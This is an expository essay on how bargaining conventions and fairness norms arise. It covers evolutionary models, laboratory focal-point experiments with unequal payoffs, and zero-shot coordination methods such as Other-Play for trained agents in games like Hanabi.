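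Ken Binmore, in *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998) and *Natural Justice* (2005), argues that fairness norms evolved to help groups choose among the enormous number of equilibria in the game of everyday social life. On his account, groups that could settle on an equilibrium quickly had an advantage over groups that fought about it. Fairness norms can only select arrangements that would be stable anyway, because no outside power enforces the others.

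Together, these arguments make a strong case for following the local convention. Someone who acts on a private theory of justice among people who expect a different division will often get nothing and leave their partner with nothing. Following the convention avoids this, and people have already made plans based on it. The convention also gives them a shared standard for telling a reasonable demand from a greedy one, which the competing bargaining rules failed to provide.

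People can also arrive at a standard of fairness without reasoning their way to it. In *Learning Bargaining Conventions* (2018), Vanderschraaf shows that bargainers who follow a simple rule for learning from experience can settle on a variety of conventions in the same problem. He concludes that equal shares of the good and equal gains in payoff are the two conventions likely to become focal, and that equal gains tend to prevail where the two differ.

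### Which custom survives

Young's *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993) turns this kind of story into mathematics. Two populations, such as landlords and tenants, bargain repeatedly over a fixed sum. Each round goes as follows:

1. Chance picks one person from each population.
2. Each of them looks at a random sample of recent rounds and counts what people on the other side demanded.
3. Each makes the demand that would do best, on average, against that sample.
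4. Once in a while, through carelessness or curiosity, one of them makes some other demand instead.
5. If the two demands fit within the sum, both people get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. The new demands join the record and the oldest drop out.

In a small game that illustrates the model, an A and a B divide 10 units, and each may ask for 4, 5 or 6. The table lists A's payoff first.

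| | B asks 4 | B asks 5 | B asks 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A asks 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | **4, 6** |
| A asks 5 | 5, 4 | **5, 5** | 0, 0 |
| A asks 6 | **6, 4** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The three pairs in bold use up the 10 units exactly, and each is an equilibrium. If the record contains only one of these pairs, every sample from it does too, and without mistakes the custom would last forever.

Suppose that everyone samples 30 past demands and that the custom is 5 each, but some Bs ask for 6 by mistake. An A who asks for 5 gets nothing from these Bs, while an A who asks for 4 always gets 4. Asking for 4 becomes as good as asking for 5 once these mistakes make up a fifth of A's sample, or 6 of the 30 demands. Under the custom that gives B 6 units, the mistakes that matter are As asking for 5. A B who asks for 6 gets nothing from these As, so asking for 5 becomes as good as asking for 6 once their demands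 make up a sixth of B's sample, or 5 of the 30.

A move away from equal division therefore needs at least six mistakes, while a move back needs only five. When mistakes are rare, six are much less likely than five, so as the error rate shrinks towards zero, the population spends nearly all its time at equal division. Young calls such a state stochastically stable.

The reason is that a person who gets 6 loses a smaller fraction by giving up one unit than a person who gets 5, and so gives in sooner. If people can make much finer demands, the surviving custom is close to the one at which both sides would lose the same fraction of their utility by making a small concession. That custom also maximizes the product of their gains, so Nash's rule gets a third foundation, which doesn't require people to know any axioms or make counter-offers. In *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*,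 Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999) let some players respond to the reply they expect from the other side. This sometimes gives those players an advantage, but the Nash solution still survives if everyone is equally well informed about the past.

The outcome depends on that last condition. Suppose the Bs sample 60 past demands while the As still sample 30. It now takes 10 mistakes to move the Bs off demanding 6 units, but still only 6 mistakes to move the As off equal division, so the custom that survives gives the Bs 6 units. The sum and each side's need for it are the same as before. The Bs get more only because a few unusual demands are less likely to change what they do. Young also proved that equal division survives again if people sometimes change sides, so that former tenants bargain as landlords.

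Which rule survives also depends on the kind of mistakes people make. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* compares models in which the two sides must settle on the same contract. The next table shows which rule each type of mistake favours in the long run.

| | Mistakes in any direction | Mistakes only in one's own favour |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes equally likely | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Nash |
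| Costly mistakes less likely | a new "Logit" solution | Egalitarian |

So we can't use custom to settle the dispute between the bargaining rules unless we know how people err. But Young (1998), in *Conventional Contracts*, finds that learning of this kind tends to select efficient contracts with payoffs near the middle of the efficient range. This gives conventionalists some theoretical reason to expect moderate customs between groups that are equally placed and equally informed.

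### Customs that depend on who you are

Equal division has an even bigger advantage when everyone belongs to a single population and nobody can tell people apart. It is then the only custom in which everyone makes the same demand and nothing is wasted. In the only other stable pattern, two thirds of the people ask for 4 and one third ask for 6. Everyone then averages 4, one unit less than under equal division, because two people who ask for 4 leave some units unclaimed, and two who ask for 6 get nothing. *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022) credits the philosopher Brian Skyrms with showing that populations are more likely to end up at equal division than in this wasteful mixture.

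Her objection is that real societies contain groups that people can recognise, and that this changes the result. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) made this point earlier with a computer simulation in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*. Each of 100 simulated people had a dark or light tag, which had no bearing on ability or need, and could demand 30, 50 or 70 percent of a pie. Everyone remembered the last 20 demands they had faced and the tags of the people who made them. They usually chose the best reply to past demands from people with their current partner's tag, but one time in five they chose at random.

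After 225 rounds in one run of the simulation, agents with the same tag were splitting the pie equally, but darks were demanding 70 from lights and lights were asking for 30. No agent was prejudiced or used force. The lights had correctly learned that darks made high demands, and the darks had correctly learned that lights gave way. In another run, the darks shared equally among themselves and dominated the lights, who also quarrelled with one another.

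These runs are illustrations and don't show how often such customs arise. O'Connor notes that the two groups in this model reach equal division more often than not. In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), she examines a range of other models and finds that unequal customs are highly likely under many reasonable conditions. They require only that people notice the groups, treat them differently and learn to do what benefits themselves. In *Persistence of discrimination*, Weisbuch (2018) rebuilt the tag model with players who think in more elaborate ways, and he interprets the result differently. His version predicts that existing biases grow stronger and then persist, rather than that classes appear from nothing.

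Equal division does win eventually. Axtell and colleagues report that it is the only stochastically stable outcome, both between and within groups, when memories are long enough, the population is large relative to memory length and mistakes are rare. But reaching it can take far longer than the few thousand bargains a person might live through. Even without tags, 10 people with memories of 13 rounds needed over 100,000 rounds on average to get from the wasteful mixture to equal division. With tags, escapes from the class system were so rare, even with only 10 people in each group, that the researchers didn't try to measure the average wait.

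### A newcomer who learns the rule

In the 10-unit game, one such convention is that people split equally within their own group, but when an A meets a B, the A asks for 4 and the B asks for 6. This is an equilibrium because an A who asks for more gets nothing and a B who asks for less gets less. It is also efficient, because every meeting uses all 10 units.

A newcomer receives an A tag, learns the rule by watching for a while, and from then on matches every partner. If half the partners are As and half are Bs, the newcomer averages 4.5 units. With a B tag, the same newcomer would also match every partner but would average 5.5 units, so the difference comes only from the tag.

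Suppose instead that the newcomer with the A tag insists on 5 from everyone. This works with other As but fails with every B, so its average payoff drops to 2.5. A tester who ranked newcomers by payoff would rank the one that asked for equal treatment last.

The moral force that Sugden describes also protects only the favoured group, the Bs. If an A breaks the convention by asking for 5, the B gets nothing and will resent it. A B who asks for 4 or 5 also breaks the convention, but the A still gets 4 and has no reason to complain. (A B could wrong an A by asking for 7, if the game allowed it.) Resentment therefore helps the Bs keep their extra unit but doesn't help the As win it back.

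The As could change this by acting together. If more than one in six of them asked for 5, and the Bs noticed, the Bs would do better by asking for 5 too. Until then, each A who asks for 5 loses 4 units at every meeting with a B. O'Connor infers that moral education or anti-bias training may do little to change such a custom, and that change needs a substantial number of people to act differently. She adds that it may help to give disadvantaged people places where they can talk and coordinate.

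Differences between the groups make matters worse. Suppose a B who fails to agree still gets 3 units from elsewhere, while an A gets nothing. Without this fallback, a B does better asking for 6 than for 4 only if more than two thirds of As ask for 4. With it, the threshold drops to one third, so Bs have less reason to learn to ask for less. (Nash's rule, which multiplies the two sides' gains over their fallbacks, would also favor giving A 4 and B 6 over equal division here, because 4 × 3 is more than 5 × 2.) O'Connor also describes models in which getting a better bargain improves a group's fallback in later bargaining, and one group always ends up with a lasting advantage.

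A difference in group size alone can have a similar effect. If As are a tenth of the population and people meet at random, nine in ten of an A's meetings are with Bs, but only one in ten of a B's meetings is with an A. As therefore learn how to deal with Bs much faster than Bs learn how to deal with As, and what they learn first is often to make the safe, low demand. Once the 4–6 convention is in place, an A averages 4.1, which is 0.9 less than under equal division, and a B averages 5.1, only 0.1 more. The effect can reverse if high demands do better early on, because the small group then learns to make high demands first.

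All of this depends on people being unable to change their tags. O'Connor reports work by Popa and colleagues in which people could adopt the other group's tag. Those getting the low share switched, so the tags stopped carrying information and the unequal convention was no longer possible.

### Judging a convention without knowing one's place in it

Binmore builds a conventionalist reply from the ideas of Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. On this view, a convention is fair if people would choose it without knowing which position they would occupy in it. Someone who might turn out to be either an A or a B seems to have no reason to want a custom that favours Bs.

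But uncertainty alone doesn't rule out that custom. If you are equally likely to be an A or a B, the 4–6 convention gives you an average of 5 units when the two groups meet, the same as equal division. If the units are utilities, Harsanyi's chooser, who maximises the average, is indifferent between the two. The tag works like the friends' shared coin, except that the coin was tossed only once, before anyone started playing.

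Binmore closes this gap by asking who would enforce the result. A person who ends up in position A can object that they never agreed to be bound by the toss, and they will demand another if nobody can compel them to accept it. An arrangement will last only if it gives neither side grounds for that demand, which leads Binmore to the egalitarian rule rather than the utilitarian one. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* notes that defences of the egalitarian rule have usually relied on this kind of symmetry, either in the problem itself or in what people know about their position.

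The reply is good, but accepting it means giving up the original claim, because it ranks conventions by a standard other than local acceptance. Our newcomer and everyone else follow the local convention perfectly, yet the convention fails that standard. Fairness now means following a convention that people would have chosen without knowing what position they would hold, and skill at learning whatever convention is in force is no evidence of fairness in that sense.

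A conventionalist could answer that the test is a custom too. Binmore suggests that people acquired the habit of imagining themselves in another's place because early humans really did change places, with food to share one week and none the next. He may well be right, but then the custom also determines whose places people imagine. In the run with the 70–30 split, the darks shared equally with other darks and the lights with other lights. Each group might pass the test among its own members without anyone thinking to include the other group. Young's result on changing sides and Popa and colleagues' on changing tags suggest that equal division does well without much help from moral imagination where people actually trade places. The test therefore matters most where they can't.

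Another long-standing problem is how to compare an A's gain with a B's. Binmore holds that each culture has its own way to do this. He accepts that over time these comparisons shift to reflect the balance of power, until the "fair" division is the one that bargaining would have produced. If people come to count 4 units for an A as equal to 6 for a B, the 4–6 convention is fair under the egalitarian rule. On his account, judgments of fairness matter most when circumstances have just changed and the comparisons haven't yet adjusted.

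Convention still matters. One community might divide every pie equally, while another gives As the larger share on odd days and Bs on even days, and both customs pass the test. A newcomer who insisted on equal division in the second community would cause mismatches without making anything fairer. When several customs are acceptable, following the local one is therefore usually the fair thing to do.

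It is less clear what a fair-minded person should do under a custom that fails. If an A asks for 5, the A loses 4 units and the B loses 6. If a B asks for 5 out of decency, the unit the B gives up goes to waste, because the A has already asked for 4 and gets only 4. As gain by raising their demands only when more than four in five Bs have stopped asking for 6. A decent B acting alone might therefore decide to go along with the custom, and the demands alone would not distinguish that B from one who liked having the extra unit.

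## Human experiments on focal points when interests conflict

Before a custom exists, people have no precedent to follow and must look for something else that stands out. Schelling expected this to work for dividing gains much as it works for choosing a meeting place. Economists have tested this in laboratories, first with games in which players don't care which option they match on, and then with games in which they prefer different ones. People are good at matching in the first kind, though not perfect, but a conflict of interest as small as a dollar can undo much of their success.

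### Matching when nobody minds which match

Suppose two people who can't communicate must each name a number from 1 to 100, and they win a prize if the numbers match. If they chose at random, they would win one time in a hundred. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues note in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) that people often settle on 1, 50 or 100, which makes them much more likely to win.

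In *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games*, Mehta et al. (1994) studied games in which the ways to match differ only in the names of the options. In a companion paper, *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) separated two reasons for choosing an option. An option has primary salience if it appeals to people who aren't thinking about anyone else, perhaps because it is famous or they happen to like it. It has secondary salience if people choose it because they expect it to have primary salience for others. According to the review *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, later researchers have widely replicated the finding that people easily identify focal points in pure coordination games.

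In *Explaining Focal Points*, a 2008 discussion paper later published in a journal in 2010, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues studied how people coordinate their choices. They gave around 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham lists of options under three different instructions. "Pick" meant choosing any option. "Guess" meant predicting what another person had picked. "Coordinate" meant trying to choose the same option as a partner who was trying to do the same.

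The Dutch participants treated the last two instructions very differently, even though the two sound alike. One of their lists was Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Only 17% guessed that somebody else had picked Mannheim, yet 44% chose it when they were trying to coordinate, so they can't have been relying on its popularity. Many seem to have noticed that it was the only non-capital on the list, and that their partner could notice this too.

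Economists call this team reasoning. A player looks for a rule that would be good for both players if both followed it, and then follows it. In the rival explanation, cognitive hierarchy theory, each player predicts what a less thoughtful player would do and responds to that. This theory fits the English participants' choices better. Calais was the odd one out on their list, alongside Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, but 51% guessed Paris and 61% chose it when coordinating.

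Bardsley and colleagues admired how skillfully people found a method that suited their situation. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) are less impressed in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*. They gave pairs of undergraduates in San Diego three names on cards, shuffled so that nobody could use the order, and paid each student $5 if the pair chose the same name. Other students had to find the name that differed from the other two.

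| Names on the cards | Found the city when asked for the odd one out | Chose the city when coordinating | Chance that two random players match |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 87% | 64% | 47% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 92% | 38% | 33% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 80% | 22% | 34% |

When the cards showed famous presidents, students matched no more often than the 33% expected from random choice, though presumably nearly all of them could have spotted the city if asked. The presidents' fame seems to have distracted them from a rule that would have worked.

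These students had no conflict of interest. A low match rate in a bargaining problem is therefore poor evidence that conflict caused people's failure to match, unless we also know how often people match on the same options when their payoffs are equal.

### A difference of one dollar

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) made that comparison in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. They asked people to imagine playing a game with a University of Chicago student. Each player would choose either the Sears Tower, Chicago's best-known skyscraper, or the AT&T Building across the street. Each would receive $100 if they chose the same building and nothing otherwise. Of 60 participants, 90% chose the Sears Tower, so two of them drawn at random would match 82% of the time.

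The researchers then made the payoffs slightly unequal, so that one building paid $100 to the first player and $101 to the second, and the other paid the reverse. Only 60% of 99 participants chose the Sears Tower. If players in both roles chose it at that rate, random pairs would match 52% of the time, or less if players in one role chose it more often than those in the other. At a 52% match rate, the average player would earn about $30 less than with equal payoffs, although each player's payoffs for the two buildings differed by only $1.

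Crawford and colleagues also ran games for real cash, where carelessness with imaginary money is not a concern. Their web appendix gives the instructions. In one game, students chose X or Y. If their choices matched, they received $5 each or, in the unequal version, one received $5 and the other $6. Another version of the unequal game had no letters, and students chose directly between the two divisions of the money. Summing up the experiments, *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* reports that labels work well with equal payoffs and lose much of their effect when payoffs are even slightly unequal.

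Larger prizes don't seem to solve the problem either. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, varied how much money a match was worth. When the players' payoffs were equal, higher stakes led more of them to choose the option with the salient label. When the payoffs were unequal, the match rate didn't change with the stakes. It stayed close to the rate in the equilibrium where each player chooses at random, which is almost exactly half for payoff gaps this small. In 2021, Penczynski and colleagues tried a different remedy, splitting the payoffs to draw attention to the part that both players gain by matching. That improved coordination, but conflicting interests still reduced it.

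### Why reasonable players miss each other

Crawford and colleagues explain much of this with level-k thinking, a version of cognitive hierarchy theory. A level-0 player acts on impulse. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on.

When payoffs are equal, a level-0 player chooses the famous building on impulse. A level-1 player chooses it to match the level-0 player, and a level-2 player chooses it to match the level-1 player, so they all match.

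Now suppose that a player can get $101 at one building and $100 at the other, and that level-0 players impulsively go to the building that pays them more, say 60% of the time. A level-1 player expects 0.6 × $100 = $60 from going to the partner's favourite, but only 0.4 × $101 = $40.40 from going to their own, so level-1 players give way. Two level-1 players will miss each other, because each goes to the building that the other prefers. Level-2 players expect their partners to give way, so they insist on their own favourites, and two of them will also miss each other. Only a level-1 player paired with a level-2 player will match. If everyone is at one of these two levels, and the mix is the same in both seats, the match rate cannot exceed 50%.

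A bigger gap can reverse who gives way. If the favourite pays $200 and the other building still pays $100, a level-1 player expects $80 from insisting and $60 from giving way, so level 1 now insists and level 2 gives way. This fits what Crawford and colleagues observed, which is that the pattern of failures changed in complicated ways with the size of the gap.

Level-k thinking can't fully explain how people play these games. Crawford and colleagues think some players also used team reasoning, and other experiments suggest when people are likely to do so. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, used games with three possible matches, two of which players can't tell apart. Suppose matching on either of two identical options pays each player 10, and matching on a third pays each player 9. If both players go for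 a 10, they will match only half the time and average 5, so a team would choose the 9. Faillo and colleagues found that people are less inclined to reason like this when, as here, the other matches would be better for both players, and more inclined to when the team's best choice also gives more equal payoffs than the others.

Equality is one of the things that make an option stand out to people, so someone who chooses the equal division may be good at matching, attached to equality, or both. This complicates the idea that matching and fairness are separate abilities.

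Players can have unequal payoffs without a conflict of interest over where to meet. If both buildings pay the first player $101 and the second player $100, neither player cares which one they meet at. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The pizza night game*, designed an experiment to separate the effects of inequality and conflict. They found that inequality alone didn't stop people from using labels to coordinate, and that the main obstacle was the conflict of interest.

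### Claiming objects from a table

Other experiments are more encouraging. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, gave pairs of players a stock of valuable objects. Each player proposed which objects to take, without communicating with the other. The display included cues, such as an object lying nearer to one player, that linked objects to players without changing the objects' value. These cues were powerful focal points and increased the players' total gains.

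This is close to the unequal X-or-Y game. Suppose a $5 disc is near the first player and a $6 disc is near the second, and both get nothing if they claim the same disc. If each claims the nearer disc, the first player gets $5 and the second gets $6. If each claims the farther one, these amounts are reversed. Crawford and colleagues offered their students the same two pairs of payoffs for matching, but here the players don't have to compare whole divisions. They only have to decide what to claim, and the simple rule "take what is near you" leads them to claim different discs.

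The experiments differ both in their cues and in how they present the conflict. Fame makes one building stand out, and that building happens to pay one player more. Nearness links each player to an object, somewhat as possession or ownership does. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* says that coordination failures tend to be less dramatic when players claim parts of a surplus than when they choose between divisions. Because the cue and the task change together, comparing these experiments doesn't show why.

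The two groups of experiments do not contradict each other, because a cue can help people who disagree about the best match and still help them less than it would if they agreed. Later economists have listed the bargaining experiments alongside those of Crawford and colleagues as evidence that focal points lose power when payoffs are unequal.

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, let players communicate by claiming objects in continuous time, with a deadline for reaching agreement. In some games, the researchers placed the objects so that following the spatial cues would divide them unequally or wastefully. The cues still had some influence, but players strongly tended to agree on efficient deals with as little inequality as possible.

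Success in this setting is harder to interpret than success without communication. A player who makes an incompatible claim can see the problem and withdraw it before time runs out. A pair may therefore reach a deal because both noticed the same cue, or because one held out and the other gave up. We can't tell which happened from the final division, but we might be able to from the order in which the players made and dropped their claims.

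### When claiming everything is safe

In the usual bargaining game, even a greedy player has a reason to be modest, because claiming too much risks getting nothing. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2025) removed that reason. They had 100 people play 24 different games, once each, in which players claimed valuable discs scattered on a grid. Each grid had two, four or eight discs. The rules made claiming every disc a dominant strategy, meaning it was at least as good for a player as any other claim, whatever the partner did.

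A self-interested player who understood the rules would therefore claim everything. Between 35% and 63% of players did so, depending on the game, and more than half did in only 4 of the 24 games. Most of the others claimed a share from an efficient division with the least possible inequality. Players were also more likely to claim discs near them than discs farther away.

This is better evidence about motive than any match rate. In the skyscraper game, a level-1 player goes to the partner's favourite building to get $100, not out of generosity. A player who leaves discs unclaimed when claiming them carries no risk must have another reason. Isoni and colleagues interpret the result as evidence of team reasoning, since a pair does well when both players claim compatible shares. Some players may have cared about fairness, and others may have brought habits from ordinary bargaining into a game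 where modesty had no strategic use.

The researchers also found some evidence that players whom the cues favoured sometimes declined the advantage, against both their self-interest and the local convention that the cues suggest. Such players might be generous, or they might expect their partner to resist and want to avoid a clash. Avoiding a clash gives them little reason to hold back in a game where claiming everything is the dominant strategy, so a tester could distinguish the two motives by checking whether the same person still declines the advantage there.

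### Knowing what the other side will gain

In experiments published in 1982, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan kept the bargaining problem the same and changed what the players knew about it. Two players exchanged messages to bargain over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each player's share of the tickets was their chance of winning their own prize, which was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. If they didn't agree, neither could win.

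Two ways of dividing the tickets could obviously be called equal. An even split gives both players a 50% chance of winning, worth an average of $10 to the player with the $20 prize and $2.50 to the player with the $5 prize. Giving the first player 20 tickets and the second 80 makes each player's tickets worth $4 on average.

Nash's rule recommends the even split, because the rule is scale-invariant and a win can therefore count as 1 for both players whatever their prizes are worth. Whether the players knew each other's prizes made a large difference to their agreements, although under Nash's rule it should make none. Players who knew only their own prizes tended to agree on something close to an even split, but agreements shifted toward equal expected winnings when the player with the smaller prize knew both.

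People can only propose an equal division of something they can measure, so information about the prizes let them propose equal winnings as well as equal tickets. Who has this information matters because the player with the smaller prize has the most to gain by bringing up money. That player might sincerely believe that equal winnings are fairer, or might just be using fairness as an argument for getting more tickets. The experiment would need to put the same person in both positions to find out.

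Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, tested whether hiding a partner's payoffs helps people coordinate. Players could not communicate and were told only their own payoffs. Since these were useless for predicting the partner's choice, the sensible approach was to ignore them and follow the shared cue. Players did not ignore them, and the cues had only small effects on how often they coordinated.

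Experiments have also tested which formal bargaining solution people come closest to. Steinerberger cites one by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello as some evidence for the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule over Nash's, but probably mixes up two rules that bear Kalai's name. Duffy and colleagues had buyers and sellers negotiate over a quantity of goods and a payment, and compared Nash's solution with Kalai's *proportional* solution. The proportional solution fixes the ratio between the players' gains, and becomes the egalitarian rule when that ratio is one to one. The two solutions differ when the buyer is short of money, and in that case the results favoured Kalai's.

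This doesn't establish that people are egalitarians in general, because the solution they approach seems to depend partly on which gains they can see and compare. The buyers and sellers earned real money, so they could compare their gains in a common unit. When Roth and Murnighan's players lacked such a unit, they came much closer to splitting the tickets evenly.

### From human players to trained agents

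The human results depend heavily on the knowledge and experience people bring to the laboratory. Somebody who chooses Paris has heard of Paris and can assume that an English partner has too. A player who claims the nearest disc has spent a lifetime among people who treat nearby objects as theirs. An agent trained only by self-play has none of this background. Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, but Aharon and colleagues caution against assuming that these models share people's cultural and perceptual sense of what stands out.

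For this reason, we can't infer that an agent will start failing to coordinate with its partners when their payoffs become unequal. Suppose two agents both learned to choose the first option on a list, whatever it pays. They would match every time in the $100-or-$101 game, where human players do badly, but only because the agents ignore the conflict of interest. If the payoffs were swapped, they would still match every time, but the extra dollar would go to the other player.

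An agent that leaves something for its partner may not do so for the reasons a person might. Isoni and colleagues could treat a modest claim as a clue to motive because they knew which claim would maximise a player's earnings and could expect most adults to recognise it. An agent might make the same claim because it never encountered a game in which claiming everything was safe. Computer scientists have since adapted the discs-on-a-board design for software agents, as the Bargaining Table game, and can test this explanation by changing the penalty for overlapping claims.

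Crawford and colleagues' comparison is easier to apply to AI agents than their results are. A tester can give agents the same options with equal payoffs and then with slightly unequal ones, and record the choices separately for each seat. If agents match 90% of the time in the equal game and 50% in the unequal one, they can evidently find a shared convention, but the conflict has disrupted it. If they match 90% of the time in both, the tester still has to check who gets the larger payoff and whether that changes when the agents swap seats. A single round can't show whether the agents would share the advantage over time, so some researchers use repeated games such as the Battle of the Exes, in which players can take turns.

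## Zero-shot coordination tests in games with a shared reward

Crawford and colleagues disrupted coordination between people by making their payoffs differ by a dollar. In most tests that pair trained agents with strangers, payoffs can't differ because every agent receives the same reward. Even so, agents that play almost perfectly with their training partners often fail with new ones. Researchers have made real progress on this problem, but their scores can't show whether an agent is fair.

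### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues explained the failure with a simple game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, each receives that lever's reward, and otherwise neither gets anything. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. The players share no labels for the levers, so neither can count on the other choosing "the one on the left".

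An agent that trains with a copy of itself soon settles at random on one of the nine better levers and gets a reward of 1 every time. An agent from another training run has probably settled on a different lever, so the two match about one time in nine and average 0.11. They would get 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, which gives a smaller reward but is the only one a stranger can single out. Self-play doesn't teach agents to pull it, because a pair that can agree on any lever does better with one of the other nine.

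Faillo and colleagues gave people similar games, and some players reasoned that they should choose the less valuable but distinctive option. An agent trained by self-play has no reason to choose it, because it never plays with a partner who might pick a different lever.

### What cross-play measures

An agent's policy is its complete plan for what to do in every situation it might meet. Let J(x, y) be the average total reward when policy x plays in the first seat and policy y in the second. Suppose one training run produces the pair of policies (a₁, a₂) and another run of the same algorithm produces (b₁, b₂). The self-play score of the first run is J(a₁, a₂). The cross-play score of the two runs is

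½ [J(a₁, b₂) + J(b₁, a₂)],

and the algorithm's cross-play score is the average of this over many pairs of runs. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, also give a broader version, which they credit to an earlier method called Any-Play. The formula stays the same, but the second pair of policies comes from a different algorithm.

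The broader version can change which algorithm looks better. The next table shows the average reward in the lever game when one or both agents come from self-play or from a method that always finds the 0.9 lever.

| | Partner from self-play | Partner who pulls the 0.9 lever |
|---|---|---|
| Agent from self-play | 0.11 | 0 |
| Agent that pulls the 0.9 lever | 0 | 0.9 |

The sensible choice earns no points for an agent whose partners were all trained by self-play. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) also note, in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, that an agent trained as the best reply to a population of self-play agents would pick one of the 1-point levers at random. Zero-shot coordination in its original sense assumes that the partner has also been trained to work with strangers.

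### How Other-Play works

Hu and colleagues proposed a training method called Other-Play, which goes as follows:

1. Find every relabelling of the game's states, observations and actions that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, these are the 362,880 ways to rearrange the nine 1-point levers. None of them moves the tenth.
2. At the start of each training game, give each agent its own relabelling, chosen at random. One agent's lever four may then be its partner's lever seven.
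3. Let the agents learn whatever earns the most under these conditions.

Self-play trains policies to maximise J(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play trains them to maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ. If an agent and its partner each pull the tenth lever with probability q and otherwise pull one of the other nine, their average score over the relabellings is 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9. This is 0.11 when q is 0 and reaches its maximum, 0.9, when q is 1. A private agreement to pull lever four no longer helps, because the partner's lever four could be any of the nine, so the agents can only use conventions that a stranger could also work out from the rules.

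Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give a limited number of hints about colour or number to help each other play cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25 points. Swapping the five colours doesn't change the game, so Other-Play shuffled the colours separately for each agent. The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed (the number that determines a run's random events) and the design of the neural network.

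| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Base method with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Base method with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Base method with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't predict the very large differences in cross-play. Other-Play improved cross-play a great deal, but the card-prediction task, in which agents learn to predict whether a card is playable, improved it slightly more on its own. Arbitrary choices between colours were evidently only part of the problem. An agent can treat every colour alike and still use a private code, such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't break that code, and Hu and colleagues found one of their Other-Play agents using it.

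They also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an agent trained by self-play. People averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The Other-Play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons on the same deck and tied in two. The experiment was small and tested only two agents, but it suggests that a high cross-play score can overstate how well an agent will play with people. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, more than twice its average with people.

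Treutlein and colleagues found a deeper problem with Other-Play. Several incompatible policies can tie for the best score. Suppose two players choose between two identical levers, see what happened, and choose again. If they matched the first time, both can repeat their choice or both can switch. Each plan guarantees a second match if both players follow it, and neither depends on how the levers are labeled. Other-Play therefore gives both plans the same score, and an agent that learned to repeat will fail with an agent that learned to switch.

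Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties may explain part of the gap of more than 8 points that remained in Hanabi with Other-Play alone. They add a tie-breaking rule and prove that the result is optimal for the problem as they formalise it. But the rule is itself an arbitrary agreement, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. They conclude that the formal problem doesn't capture this goal and propose letting developers share only high-level ideas about training, not code, parameters or random seeds.

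### Different developers, same method

Separate developers would each write their own code from those shared ideas, but the usual test runs one developer's code with several random seeds. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this shortcut gives misleading results. They trained Other-Play agents on the cooperative game Yokai, using 22 implementations that differed in details such as the type of neural network, its initial weights and the learning rate schedule. They ran each implementation with eight seeds, which produced 176 sets of policies.

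The researchers dropped half of the implementations because their agents didn't learn to play well enough even with their own training partners. Among the other 11, agents averaged 4.89 (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94) with partners from a different one. The second interval falls entirely within the first.

This result is encouraging for earlier work that relied on random seeds, but the experiment covers only one game, one zero-shot method and one underlying learning algorithm, as Wolski and colleagues acknowledge. A single team also wrote all the variants, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when different developers interpret the same description differently. Because every agent used Other-Play, it also doesn't test how these agents would do with partners trained with another method.

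### Learning a stranger's convention

Another approach is to expect strangers to have conventions and prepare agents to recognise them. Sriraman and colleagues argue that Other-Play is unrealistic for work with people, because people often don't choose the option that symmetry picks out. They bring habits from their circumstances and earlier partners.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, produce varied training partners by penalising them for entering certain situations, which forces them to find other ways to do the task. In one game, four agents start in the middle of a grid with four goals and earn the most when each reaches a different goal, which they can do in 24 ways. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 990 with their training partners and 77 with agents from other runs. Agents trained with the penalised partners scored 982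 and 957 in the same two tests.

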